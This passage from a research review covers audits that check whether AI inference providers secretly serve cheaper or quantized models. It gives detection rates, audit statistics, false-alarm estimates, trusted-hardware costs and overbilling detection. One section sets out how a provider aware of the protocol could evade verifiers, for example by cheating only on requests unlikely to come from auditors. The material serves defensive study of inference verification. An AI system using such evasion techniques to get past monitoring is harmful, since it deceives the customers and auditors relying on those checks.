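The auditor flags an answer if too many of its tokens exceed a set distance. With the limit set so that it almost never flagged an honest answer, the auditor caught 42% to 99% of answers from a smaller model, but only 1.3% to 10.3% of those from an 8-bit copy.

#### Why a low rate can be enough

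Suppose the provider cheats on 10% of requests and the auditor recognises 1% of the cheated answers. Each audit then has a 0.1% chance of catching the provider, so 3,000 audits have a 95% chance of producing at least one flag.

To protect honest providers, Guo and colleagues accept up to three flags among 3,000 audits a day. The chance of exceeding that limit is about 35% on any one day and 95% at least once in a week.

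The method works only against widespread cheating. If the provider cheats on 1% of requests instead of 10%, the chance of four or more flags drops to about 0.03% a day, or less than 1% in a month. The method also fails if the provider can tell auditors from customers, so auditors would need realistic accounts, prompts and usage patterns.

#### False alarms and trusted hardware

Guo and colleagues estimate that the auditor wrongly flags fewer than one in 100,000 honest answers. They could not measure such a low rate directly, so they fitted a statistical model to the most extreme honest results. They then tested the auditor on about 900 requests per model that they had not used to set the limits, and it flagged none of the honest answers. Those 900 trials only show that the rate is probably below 0.33%. At 0.33%, an honest provider would receive about ten flags a day and fail the audit, so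 the protection for honest providers depends on the fitted model.

Recording the scores reduced the provider's throughput by 0.3% to 1.0%. For the proof, Guo and colleagues reran the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that can certify which program it ran. The rerun took 400 to 900 times as long as the original inference on a GPU. This prototype avoids trusted GPUs but still relies on a trusted processor, although they describe their method as needing no trusted hardware. A cryptographic proof could replace the trusted processor, but it would require much more computation.

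The auditor could also detect a provider that bills for tokens it never generated, which matters when a model's reasoning is hidden from the customer. Guo and colleagues argue mathematically that such billing is a special case of using a different model, but they did not test it separately.

### Adaptive cheats, mixed hardware and live traffic

A provider that knows the whole protocol could combine several weaknesses by keeping its errors just within the tolerance, making larger changes in layers that the verifier rarely checks, and cheating only on requests that are unlikely to come from an auditor. Existing tests cover these strategies separately. Baser and colleagues tested a provider that knows how the verifier selects layers, and Anchuri and colleagues tried to forge traces for their random-path check. Neither experiment shows how often a provider would succeed if it used all the available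 information at once.

Evidence about false alarms on different hardware is also limited. TOPLOC's tests covered two types of GPU, while Guo and colleagues used only one in their experiments. Liu varied the number formats and attention programs. VeriLLM's false rejection rate of 1.9% shows that differences between honest runs can be a practical problem. Baser and colleagues report no comparable figure.

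All these detection rates come from experiments in which the researchers controlled both the provider and the verifier. In a live service, changes in traffic or software can alter rounding, so an error limit that once accepted honest runs may later reject them. Mantissa errors in the *TOPLOC* experiments grew moderately over 2,048 tokens, but reasoning models can write much longer answers, so it is uncertain how large the errors would become.

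A provider could measure false alarms on its own traffic by having one group of its machines check answers from another. Customers would also need results from an outside auditor, because the provider could choose which measurements to publish.
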